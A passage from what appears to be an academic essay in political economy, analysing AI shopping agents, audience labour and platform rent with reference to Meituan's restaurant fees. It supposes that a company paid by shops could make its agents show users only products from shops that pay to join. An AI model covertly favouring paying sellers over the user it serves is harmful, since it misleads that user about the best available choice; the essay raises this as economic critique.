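The second answer is consistent, and it is what Marx would say about the robot taxi. But it concedes a lot, because if a machine can do the audience's work without changing what the shop receives, that work does not explain what the shop was willing to pay for.

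Markelj and Celis Bueno's description fits the agent better than it fits the bot. The purchase depends on the woman's request, the model, the shops' websites and the payment system, and none of these could complete it alone. The purchase might also be what they call an enabling connection, if it saves her an evening and she likes the shoes.

How much the company can earn from the arrangement depends on whom the agent serves. A woman who pays a subscription for her agent might reasonably expect it to find her the best pair of shoes at the lowest price. If every agent did this, makers of similar shoes would have to cut their prices until they had little surplus left to spend on being found, and fees and advertising revenue would both shrink. A company that earns its money from shops has a reason to prevent this, and could do so by showing its agents only the products of shops that pay to join.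 Such a payment would resemble the joining fee Meituan charges restaurants, which Lin and Xiong classify as rent.
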